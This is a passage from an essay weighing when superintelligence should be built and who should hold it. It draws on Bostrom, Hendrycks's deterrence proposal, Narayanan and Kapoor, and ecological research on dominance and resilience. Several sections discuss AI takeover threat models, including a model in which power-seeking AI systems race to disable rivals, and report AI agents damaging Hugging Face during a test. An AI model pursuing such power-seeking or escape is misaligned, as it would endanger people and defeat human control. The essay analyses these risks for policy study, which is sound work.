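Even if nobody built superintelligence, a nuclear war or an engineered disease could end humanity. The formula with L leaves out such risks to future generations. An aligned superintelligence might prevent both, which gives people who care about the distant future their own reason to move fast.

A house with faulty wiring might burn down in any given year, but repairing it might also start a fire. Philosophers call the yearly danger of leaving things as they are a state risk, and the one-off danger of changing them a transition risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) applies this distinction to technological progress as a whole.

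A very simple model, which Bostrom summarises, finds the best moment for the repair. Suppose the only aim is humanity's survival, and that an aligned superintelligence would end all danger while a misaligned one would kill everyone. Let b be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The chance that humanity comes through is then

(chance of surviving until the launch) × (1 − c).

With each year of waiting, the first factor shrinks at rate b while the second grows as research lowers c. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal. If research lowers c at rate k, as before, that happens when

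c = b / (b + k).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with human extinction in place of a single person's death. The table again assumes that research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Yearly danger of waiting | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (extinction) | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 1% (extinction) | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
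| 2.5% (one's own death, as in Bostrom's model) | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |

Someone whose goal is humanity's survival, and who puts the yearly danger from other sources at one in a thousand, should wait 29 years in a case where Bostrom's focus on the interests of existing people would favour waiting eight months. The exposure argument therefore supports haste only if the other dangers are large, and nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened. The model also provides a possible reason why governments may launch too early. If a government faces a 1 per cent yearly danger of being destroyed in a war, while humanity as a whole faces 0.1 per cent, it will accept about nine times the risk that would be best for humanity.

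One weakness of the model is its assumption that protection arrives all at once, with the most dangerous system. Weaker AI could help design vaccines or repair insecure software while developers hold back anything stronger. Bostrom is doubtful about relying on this period. He expects systems just short of superintelligence to raise death rates before they lower them, because new medicines must pass long trials while new weapons need not. He concludes that any pause close to superintelligence should be short. But AI creates much of this risk, so his reasoning leaves room for an earlier slowdown, before developers have built the systems that make waiting dangerous.

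Another assumption in the model is that a successful launch ends all danger for good, so the superintelligence never fails to protect the world. This matters for resilience, because a world that relied on a single superintelligence to stop every war and epidemic would have no backup if it failed. If some yearly danger remained after a successful launch, the gain from launching would be smaller and it would be best to wait longer.

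### What builds up during a pause

Some people oppose delay because they think faster work now may make AI progress more gradual, and that gradual progress may matter more than extra years. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the common arguments against a slowdown. OpenAI favoured an early start in 2023 for a similar reason.

A ban on large training runs can create an overhang, a build-up of potential progress that developers can use all at once when the ban ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs doubles every year, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these trends multiply what developers can do by six each year. If governments ban large training runs for two years and both trends continue, developers can do 36 times as much when the ban ends as when it began. Without the ban,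 people would have met the same increase in several steps and learned something from each. Bostrom adds a more extreme possibility, in which a ban lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary home computers and nobody can govern those models.

For the jump to be this large, companies would have to keep adding chips that they were not allowed to use for their largest models. They might do so for a while, since the chips can also run existing models, but a long ban would make the investment less attractive. Researchers would also have to keep improving methods that they could not test at full scale, and the government would have to lift the ban all at once. If it instead raised a limit on training step by step, capabilities could rise more gradually, as long as it could still enforce the limit.

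Even with a full overhang, the strongest systems still arrive up to two years later than they would have, which gives safety researchers more time to work. But society loses practice with the intermediate systems. An overhang therefore harms a plan for preparing hospitals and courts more than a plan for alignment research, as long as the researchers can make progress with the models they already have.

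A delay can also cover the inputs to AI development. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If governments stopped only the growth in chips, the jump in the example would shrink from 36-fold to 9-fold, and if they also stopped the improvement in methods, there would be no jump.

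But the more a ban covers, the more power its enforcers need. Bostrom warns that strict global enforcement could lead towards totalitarian rule, while loose enforcement would leave the work to secret programmes and uncooperative states. An authority able to stop chip-making and research everywhere would be close to a singleton, so eliminating the overhang completely could create another kind of dominance. Short delays largely avoid this dilemma. On the figures above, an increase of about 1.6 times would accumulate during the 90-day wait in Amodei's plan.

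The overhang argument is also hard to reconcile with "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers hurry to build superintelligence and hold it back until it is ready, the public has to adjust to it all at once. Bostrom accepts that a real launch might be a series of smaller deployments, which would reduce the problem. In that case, his advice requires developers to keep releasing weaker systems while they work towards superintelligence.

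AI Impacts also lists the argument that safety work may go best just before developers build the dangerous system, because researchers don't know what they are dealing with until then. Amodei reasons similarly when he says a pause in 2023 would have been pointless but a slowdown now is worthwhile. He and Bostrom both want to save the delay for a late stage, but they differ on whether that stage has begun. Bostrom wrote months before the attack on Hugging Face that helped persuade Amodei.

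### Progress that nobody should brake

All the arguments so far would favour waiting if the numbers were different. Guillaume Verdon, founder of the chip company Extropic, advocates speed less conditionally. He promoted effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos until *Forbes* revealed his identity, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarise the position as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". His opponent in that debate, Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also favours acceleration but wants more care. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, according to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

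These are separate questions. If nobody can change the speed of AI, urging people to go faster is as pointless as urging them to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed their own work, which suggests that people have some influence over the pace. An accelerationist can reply that a delay of a few weeks at one company proves little while its rivals carry on.

The claim that nobody *should* steer is harder to dismiss, because whoever sets the pace for everyone holds great power. Mowshowitz supports pacing, but in *The Pacing of the Frontier* he accepts that some group would have to choose a path on humanity's behalf and that people have reason to worry about this. He wants to look for the least bad way to do it. He also thinks the two sides imagine different futures. Opponents of pacing want AI to go "fast", but they expect progress that is rapid by historical standards and still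 far slower than what supporters of pacing fear. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine over twenty years has little reason to slow it down, but might feel differently if convinced that AI would soon be designing its own successors without human help.

In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identifies three claims in the open letter that AI companies' employees signed in the summer: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. An opponent can accept the first two and still reject the third, for instance because a slowdown would postpone too many benefits. The institute says that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly".

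President Trump's refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 matters more in practice than any of these arguments. Amodei's plan relies on governments to set limits that bind every company, so much of it cannot happen while the refusal lasts. A government that expects a rival such as China to overtake it would see waiting as dangerous and, under the survival model, would accept more risk from AI.

Not all accelerationists oppose pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a soldiers' saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Going slower could be faster overall if it prevents accidents that halt work. Suppose a hurried company takes twelve steps a year but has a one-in-three chance each year of an accident that stops its work for six months. It loses two steps a year on average, so it does no better than a careful company that takes ten steps a year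 without accidents. If accidents are more likely or the stoppages longer, the careful company gets ahead.

Whether caution raises the average speed of deployment depends on how often haste causes accidents and how long the resulting stoppages last. This argument also gives an accelerationist no reason to go slower than the pace that maximizes average speed. A society that needs ten years to train new clerks and rebuild its backups might want a much slower pace.

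## The case for spreading capability and the case for keeping it in few hands

People who agree on how soon powerful AI should arrive may still disagree about who should have it. A government could race to build superintelligence in one guarded laboratory, or a society could move slowly and give each new system to everybody. Each of the four combinations of fast or slow development with narrow or wide access has at least one supporter.

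The accelerationist Guillaume Verdon wants AI to advance fast and spread widely. Others want a single project to win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are closest to favouring slow development and narrow access. They support a standoff between great powers that may delay superintelligence, and they want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Vitalik Buterin, who debated Verdon, is closer to favouring slow development and wide access. He wants to speed up technologies that defend people and disperse power, but has warned against rushing to superintelligent AI. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also lean this way. They would rather have many superintelligent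 systems than one, and one measure they favour, limiting every developer's resources, would also slow AI research as a whole.

Wide access to a model can spread control over it without adding response diversity. If a billion people used one company's model over the internet, the company could shut out anyone who misused it, but if the model failed, it would fail for all of them. If the company instead published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work, anyone could run a copy. Nobody could then take the model back, and every copy would still have the same flaws.

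### Why power may need help to spread

Buterin argued in a December 2025 essay on the balance of power that economies of scale now outweigh the forces that used to disperse power. He proposed compulsory diffusion, meaning rules that require those who are ahead to share some of what gave them their lead.

An advantage of scale may not correct itself. Suppose a company has 30 per cent of a market and grows by 30 per cent a year, while its rivals grow by 10 per cent. After ten years it has about 70 per cent. If a rule forces it to share enough of its methods to raise its rivals' growth to 25 per cent, and its own growth stays the same, it ends up with 39 per cent. Such a rule can therefore reduce dominance without slowing the leader, although in practice a company that must share its methods may invest less in finding new ones.

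Supporters of wide access often contrast two ways powerful AI could turn out safe. The most trustworthy builders could happen to finish first, and their system could become a single dominant and benevolent power. Or nearly everyone could have powerful AI, with people and institutions keeping one another in check. These supporters argue that history favours the second, because some of the worst catastrophes of the last century followed from one government or ruler having too much power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. They conclude that whoever wants to concentrate AI bears the burden of proof.

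The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has weakened that comparison, because the fear no longer rests on thought experiments alone. History is also less reassuring about some technologies than others. For example, few people would feel safer if every country had nuclear weapons.

A related proposal is to have several independently designed AI systems check one another's work. The benefit depends on how independent the designs really are. Suppose that each of three systems misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of harmful actions get past all three. But if half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 5 per cent get through, and adding more systems with the same blind spot barely helps.

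### Brakes on diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for wide access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and find limits on the speed of each.

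Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Such caution is sensible. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

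Habits and organisations also take time to change. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Product development is also slower when a system must learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers could not let them crash while learning.

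If this is right, premise 3 of the argument for gradual deployment is false. Laboratories could make very fast progress without AI dominating society, because people would adopt it no faster than they could reorganise around it. The usage figures are now two years old, but the argument depends more on whether organisations quickly hand over consequential decisions, and the two authors say the speed of adoption needs continued monitoring.

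Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the speed of AI research has little direct effect on risk, since both benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI. The July attack counts against this, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Hugging Face needed strong defences whoever attacked it, and that strengthening such defences is the core of their policy.

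The essay argues that most protection should be placed where an attack would do its harm, rather than in the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so refusing all such requests fails honest users, while accepting them helps some thieves. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraud written by either humans or AI. AI can also improve these defenses, and the essay cites Google's use of language models to find more security flaws in widely used software.

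The essay opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting how many organisations can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on publishing weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. The market would also depend on fewer models, and a flaw in one would expose every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which could spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. In the variance formula, nonproliferation raises the concentration index H and probably the correlation r. It also leaves safety research to the few people with full access, and encourages governments to neglect the defences they would need if someone stole or copied a restricted model.

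Instead, the two authors want governments to build resilience, in much the same sense as Holling's ecological resilience. Some of their measures would help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting the free press and labour markets;
- employing more technical experts in government;
- setting up early warning systems and requiring companies to report accidents;
- helping defenders, such as software companies, to adopt AI.

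Other measures, including open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one, would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The essay acknowledges this conflict and also recommends these measures, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

A larger gap is military AI, which the essay calls a real concern but leaves out because it needs separate analysis. Much of the case for keeping capability in few hands starts from the threat of states and terrorists who want AI because it can do harm.

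### When one misuser is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Students could soon have worked out the method. Governments could have banned glass and raided homes, but Bostrom expects many cities would have been destroyed anyway, by extortionists, people seeking revenge or people who were merely curious. He regards it as luck that a real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

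He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent every serious crime, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

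The danger grows quickly with the number of holders. If each of N holders independently has a chance p of misusing a technology in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 1,000 holders each independently have a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing the capability in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With ten such holders it is 1 per cent. To get the same 1 per cent with 1,000 holders, each holder's chance of misuse would have to be about a hundred times lower. If a single misuse is enough to devastate civilisation, having many responsible holders does not help, because the other 999 cannot undo the damage.

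The formula assumes independence. If a shared cause, such as a war, tempts many holders at once, more years pass without any misuse, but a bad year brings many attacks together. It also assumes that every attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that defences stop a share d of attempts. The chance of a successful attack becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ᴺ,

and defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts bring the risk from 1,000 holders down to 1 per cent a year. That is as low as the risk from ten holders with no defences at all. Someone who expects wide access to produce such defences can accept the arithmetic and still want to spread the technology.

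Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, disaster isn't inevitable, because a vulnerability can close when an affordable protection appears. But he thinks a general defence against dangerous inventions would need constant surveillance of people everywhere, in some cases before the invention exists. That defence would revive the fear of dominance, because a body able to run the surveillance would hold enormous power over everyone else, and it might be impossible to replace if it failed or became oppressive.

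Targeted measures would concentrate much less power. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory owning a machine to make it.

### A standoff between great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They propose to keep weaponisable AI from rogue actors in three ways. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium by licensing sales, inspecting buyers and requiring the chips to transmit their approximate location. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft. They would also build safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests.

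Chips are the most practical point of control, because they are physical objects that few companies can make, while methods and data are easy to copy. This partly rebuts Narayanan and Kapoor's charge that nonproliferation is impossible to enforce, but not their point about falling costs. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every year, a model that needs 1,000 chips today will need only about 30 in five years, so a limit on chips has to keep tightening.

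Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers. They expect that no government would let a rival build a superintelligence, because their countries would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Any country that tries to gain a monopoly should therefore expect sabotage, from spying and hidden interference in training runs to, if necessary, missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack. To keep deterrence stable, they want countries to make their threats clear in advance, place data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

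This also explains why they reject a Manhattan Project for AI. Its data centres would be visible to satellites and open to attack long before they produced anything. They want only a few actors to have powerful AI, but they think an attempt by one to gain sole control of it could start a war.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither government would have a clear sign of when to attack, so each would watch the other with growing suspicion and might attack by mistake. He adds that the Cold War doctrine kept the peace because each side could strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

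Mazarr mainly disagrees about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects thousands of small steps, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and not in others, so that no country gains complete dominance all at once. The dangers would then come as a series of separate incidents, such as an attack on a power grid or an AI system escaping control, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little about them.

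He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" with four parts:

- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.
- Each watches closely for misuse, loss of control and sudden progress elsewhere.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society prepares for shocks through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice in working when systems are down.

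The last part matters most to Mazarr, and it would give the tax office in the earlier example a reason to keep its clerks in practice. The plan is weaker where it depends on gradual progress. If AI systems begin to design their successors and one country suddenly pulls far ahead, its rival may think a promise of restraint is foolish. Mazarr concedes that leaders will act on what they believe about the pace of progress, whether or not they are right. He thinks resilience would still absorb part of the shock, which is more plausible for cyberattacks than for a new disease.

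### Whether one system or many will emerge

All these proposals assume that people can choose how many powerful AI systems there will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, examine what would happen if the systems settled it among themselves. They consider AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically. The first would have a reason to disable the others before they could resist it. Let A be the time it needs to prepare an attack, D the time the second system needs to prepare a defence, and L the time by which the second lags behind. In the simplest version of the model, one system prevails if

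A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes ten, the first system easily beats a second system that is 60 days behind. If the second system is only 15 days behind, its defence is ready after 25 days and both survive. The model favours attack from the start because the defender has to make up the lag as well as match the attacker's speed.

The inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. In one example in the draft, a reader who is fairly confident that the lag will be months while attack and defence take days must put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. In another, attack takes about 30 days, the lag is about 15 days and defence takes about three days, and the chance is 0.3 per cent. Adding more systems makes a single winner less likely, because the winner would have to defeat all the others. A system that does not know whether it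 is ahead also has more reason to defend than to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems to a single dominant one. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant system gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a friendly superintelligence. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side and might form alliances to protect it. Even with ten systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent.

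That figure again assumes that systems turn out hostile independently of one another. If all developers use the same training method and it fails, every system may turn out hostile, and the chance stays near 10 per cent however many developers there are. The draft also acknowledges that humanity could die in a war between AI systems. More developers would also make it harder for people to agree not to build such systems at all.

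The effect of a general slowdown on this contest is uncertain. According to the draft, limits on everyone's resources should favour many systems. But if research takes every developer twice as long, a two-month lag behind the leader becomes four months, which helps the leader unless attacks also take much longer to prepare.

### Whether defence can keep up

The same arithmetic gives both the 65 per cent chance of at least one friendly system and the 63 per cent chance of at least one misuser, but the two results support opposite policies. It makes sense to spread AI widely if one good defender can protect everybody, and to restrict it if one attacker can ruin everybody.

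Both camps accept that the choice depends on whether a technology favours attack or defence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a technology with both civilian and military uses should be spread widely if it favours defence, and restricted if it favours attack and could do harm on a large scale. They consider the choice debatable for technologies that favour attack but do only local harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI tools that find security flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance shifts away from defence. The two camps disagree on the factual question of whether defenders can keep up when attackers have the same tools.

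For software, a simple model shows how both cases could be partly right. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The attacker and defender use equally good AI, and each independently finds the same share of the flaws. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw the defender has not repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance if every repair is installed | Attacker's chance if 5% of repairs are never installed |
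|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 99.4% |

When attackers and defenders both start with poor tools for finding flaws and improve them, the attacker gains first, because each side finds many flaws that the other has missed. The defender comes out ahead only when the tools find almost every flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's work on this pattern, in which small investments favour attack and large ones may favour defence. The right-hand column adds what Hendrycks and colleagues call patch lag, the delay in fixing known flaws. A web browser updates itself within days, but a water plant may run software whose maker no longer exists, or may be unable to stop its machines for a repair, so better tools for finding flaws do little to protect it.

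The most useful evidence would come from counting successful break-ins rather than flaws found. Researchers could give attacking and defending teams the same AI and have them compete on copies of real systems, including old industrial ones. Records from hospitals and power companies could show whether AI shortens the time to install a repair by more than it shortens the time attackers need to exploit the flaw. If it does, and intrusions fall as defenders gain access, the case for spreading capability becomes stronger. If old systems stay exposed for years, giving defenders early access through staged release may help only those who can install repairs before the wider release.

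Defence looks harder in biology, because a pathogen keeps copying itself while researchers look for a treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that some advanced AI systems without safeguards outperform experts on many virology tests. But answering test questions is different from growing a virus, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much dangerous information is already online. Researchers could measure how much AI helps in practice by having beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without it. They could also send disguised test orders to DNA suppliers to find out how many dangerous sequences the suppliers fail to catch.

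Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop biological attacks when someone buys the materials, and Bostrom would place some of his controls there too. Both camps could therefore support strict screening of DNA orders. They would still disagree about whether the AI model also needs restrictions. The need for those restrictions depends largely on how many dangerous orders the screening misses.

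## Does a dominant species make an ecosystem less resilient?

The first premise of the case for gradual deployment is that a dominant component removes variety and backups from the system it joins. Much of its appeal comes from ecology, where researchers have tested versions of it for more than fifty years. They have mostly found that dominant species crowd out others. It is less clear whether the ecosystem then breaks more easily, because many dominant species are more stable than the ones they displace.

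### Why more species can mean less stability

Complex ecosystems such as tropical forests, coral reefs and seashores are common, which led ecologists to suspect that complexity itself makes an ecosystem stable (Jacquet, 2016). In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, found a mathematical reason to expect complexity to make ecosystems less stable.

May considered S species at an equilibrium, where their numbers stay constant until something disturbs them. Each species on its own would return to its usual number after a small disturbance, and he measured time in units that make this rate of return 1. He then let the species affect one another at random. Any two interact with probability C, which ecologists call the connectance. An effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical strength is s. If x is the list of small departures from equilibrium, then

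dx/dt = Ax,

where A is a table of every species' effect on every other, with −1 down the diagonal for each species' own return. The disturbance dies away only if all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. (The eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink.) As Allesina and Tang (2012) explain in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, the eigenvalues of a large random system lie in a circle centred on −1 with radius s√(SC). The whole circle lies to the left of zero, and the community is stable, only if

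s√(SC) < 1.

If s is 0.3 and C is 0.1, the number of species must stay below 1/(0.3² × 0.1), or about 111. A community of 80 species would very probably return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and one of 150 very probably would not. If the interactions were a third as strong (s = 0.1), the limit would rise to 1,000 species.

This did not show that diversity destabilises real ecosystems, partly because species do not interact at random. Allesina and Tang extended May's method to specific kinds of interaction and found that predator–prey links are stabilising. A surplus of rabbits feeds more foxes, which then eat the surplus. Competition is destabilising, because a species that gains ground weakens its rival and so gains more. A web of tightly coupled predators and prey can be stable at any size. But Allesina and Tang also found that predator–prey networks are less likely to be stable when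 they have a realistic food-web structure, so order alone does not exempt real food webs from May's limit.

The arrangement of links between species affects stability, as well as their number. May drew on computer trials by Mark Gardner and W. Ross Ashby in which a community of 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links had almost no chance of being stable. When the same 12 species formed three separate groups of four, with 45 per cent of the possible links inside each group, the chance rose to 35 per cent.

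May's definition of stability is also very strict. It requires every species to return to its old numbers, which is Holling's engineering resilience applied to each species separately. A meadow can fail this test and still grow the same amount of grass every year, if one species expands as another shrinks. In *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities*, ecologists analysed more than 8,000 plots on five continents and found that single populations, especially those of dominant species, tend to be less steady where there are more species. This gives May's warning some support for single species, but leaves open whether the total is also less steady.

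### Variety as insurance

The main theory of how variety affects an ecosystem's total productivity is the insurance hypothesis, from Yachi and Loreau's *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (1999). It holds that an ecosystem with many species is more likely to have some that keep functioning when others fail. Variety can reduce the swings in total productivity (a "buffering effect") and raise its average (a "performance-enhancing effect").

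Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally common. A field of either grass alone swings between 10 and 2 and averages 6. A field with half of each yields 6 every year, which removes the swings but keeps the same average. If the grass that suits the weather also spreads over the ground the other leaves bare, the yield rises towards 10 every year, by an amount that depends on how fast that grass can spread. If both grasses yielded 10 tonnes in wet years and 2 in dry ones, a mixed field would swing as much as a field of either alone.

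*Biodiversity Increases the Resistance of Ecosystem Productivity to Climate Extremes* (Isbell, Craven and colleagues, 2015) combined 46 experiments that varied the number of plant species in grassland. During unusually wet or dry periods, productivity changed by about 50 per cent in plots with one or two species and by about 25 per cent in plots with 16 to 32. The difference held for brief and long events and for moderate and extreme ones. A year later, productivity had often returned to normal or overshot it, and the diverse plots had no detectable advantage in recovery.

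Isbell and colleagues use "resilience" to mean only the speed of recovery, so by their definition variety improved resistance but not resilience. In the broader sense, which includes absorbing the shock, the diverse plots were more resilient. But most plots recovered so quickly that the shocks mainly seem not to have pushed them into a different stable state, the kind of change Holling was concerned with. The experiments also varied the number of species rather than how unequal their shares were, so they provide only indirect evidence about dominance.

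### Unequal shares under stress

In *Initial community evenness favours functionality under selective stress* (2009), Wittebolle, Marzorati and colleagues mixed 18 strains of bacteria that remove nitrite, a nitrogen compound, from water. They made 1,260 small cultures, each containing all 18 strains, and varied the proportions from nearly equal to extreme dominance by one strain. They grew a third of the cultures under normal conditions, a third in the cold and a third with added salt. After 20 hours, they measured how much nitrite each culture had removed.

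The more unequal cultures removed less nitrite in salt and, to a smaller degree, under normal conditions. Inequality made no significant difference in the cold, because low temperature slowed all the strains nearly equally. Salt harmed some strains much more than others, so a dominant strain that tolerated salt partly offset the disadvantage of inequality.

Suppose ten strains each have an independent 20 per cent chance of tolerating a new stress, and any strain that can't tolerate it dies. In one culture, each strain makes up 10 per cent of the cells. In another, one strain makes up 91 per cent and the other nine make up 1 per cent each.

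| | Ten equal strains | One strain with 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of cells that survive | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that at least a tenth of cells survive | 89% | 20% |
| Chance that at least nine tenths survive | Under 0.001% | 20% |

The average loss is the same in both cultures, but the equal culture almost always suffers a partial loss, while the dominated culture loses at least 91 per cent of its cells four times in five and very few otherwise. A rare species can still refill the space after such a large loss, but more slowly than a survivor in the equal culture would. A strain that starts with a hundredth of the space needs 6.6 doublings to fill it, while one that starts with a tenth needs 3.3.

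The experiment is strong evidence about dominance itself, since the number of strains never changed. But it was done on bacteria in a laboratory. Wittebolle and colleagues tracked the effect of the starting proportions for only twenty hours, which may be too short for a rare, tolerant strain to take over.

### Dominant species that steady the whole

The ecologist Philip Grime argued in 1998 that a plant species affects its ecosystem roughly in proportion to its share of the total plant matter. On this view, which he called the mass ratio hypothesis, losing many rare species may change little as long as the dominant one stays healthy. Melinda Smith and Alan Knapp tested this in tallgrass prairie by removing less common plants and keeping the dominant grasses. Production held steady or rose in their 2003 results, according to *The role of dominant species in community organization and aboveground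 production* (Ohlert, Hallmark and colleagues, 2025). Smith and Knapp warned that losing rarer species might still gradually degrade the prairie in the long run.

*Synchrony matters more than species richness in plant community stability* (Valencia, de Bello and colleagues, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on year-to-year stability. It uses 79 datasets covering 7,788 plots of natural and semi-natural vegetation, each with at least six yearly measurements. Its main measure is synchrony, or how far species rise and fall together. Communities with lower synchrony were significantly more stable in 71 per cent of the datasets, compared with only 29 per cent for communities with more species. Across all plots, synchrony accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in stability and the number of species for 6 per cent.

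Part of the link with synchrony is arithmetic, because a total varies more when its parts rise and fall together. Valencia and colleagues measured this effect by shifting each species' record to a different starting year, which broke any real coordination between species. Synchrony then accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation, so most of the link does not come from the arithmetic.

They also found that communities with more unequal shares were steadier on average, which conflicts with the result of the bacterial experiment. They suggest that the dominant plants may be well adapted to the site and do well in most years, or that they may react differently from one another to the weather, so their swings cancel out. They advise land managers to keep a few dominant species with different adaptations instead of just adding species. In terms of the insurance hypothesis, they found that response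 diversity among the largest components matters more than the number of components.

The steady supermarket showed that a dominant component can make the total steadier, and the same formula shows how steady it has to be. Suppose one species makes up 70 per cent of a community and nine others share the rest equally. The nine each have a standard deviation of s, and the dominant has v times that. If all ten vary independently, the variance of the total is

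s²(0.7²v² + 9 × (0.3/9)²) = s²(0.49v² + 0.01).

The dominated community is steadier than a community of ten equal species, each with a standard deviation of s, as long as v is below about 0.43. If the species' fluctuations are correlated, the dominant species can vary much more and the dominated community will still be steadier.

| Community | Standard deviation, r = 0 | Standard deviation, r = 0.6 |
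|---|---|---|
| Ten equal species | 0.32s | 0.80s |
| 70% dominant, 0.3 times as variable | 0.23s | 0.42s |
| 70% dominant, 0.6 times as variable | 0.43s | 0.62s |
| 70% dominant, equally variable | 0.71s | 0.89s |

When r is 0.6, equal shares do little to cancel the swings, so the dominated community is steadier whenever v is below about 0.86.

The degree of correlation between real species therefore matters a great deal. In the plant plots, average synchrony was slightly higher than expected by chance but close to that of independent species. Animals look less independent. Most of the communities in *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* had a positive average correlation between species. In 46 per cent of communities, small differences between species still steadied the total, especially where there were many species. In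 another 38 per cent, the correlation was positive and this steadying effect was weaker.

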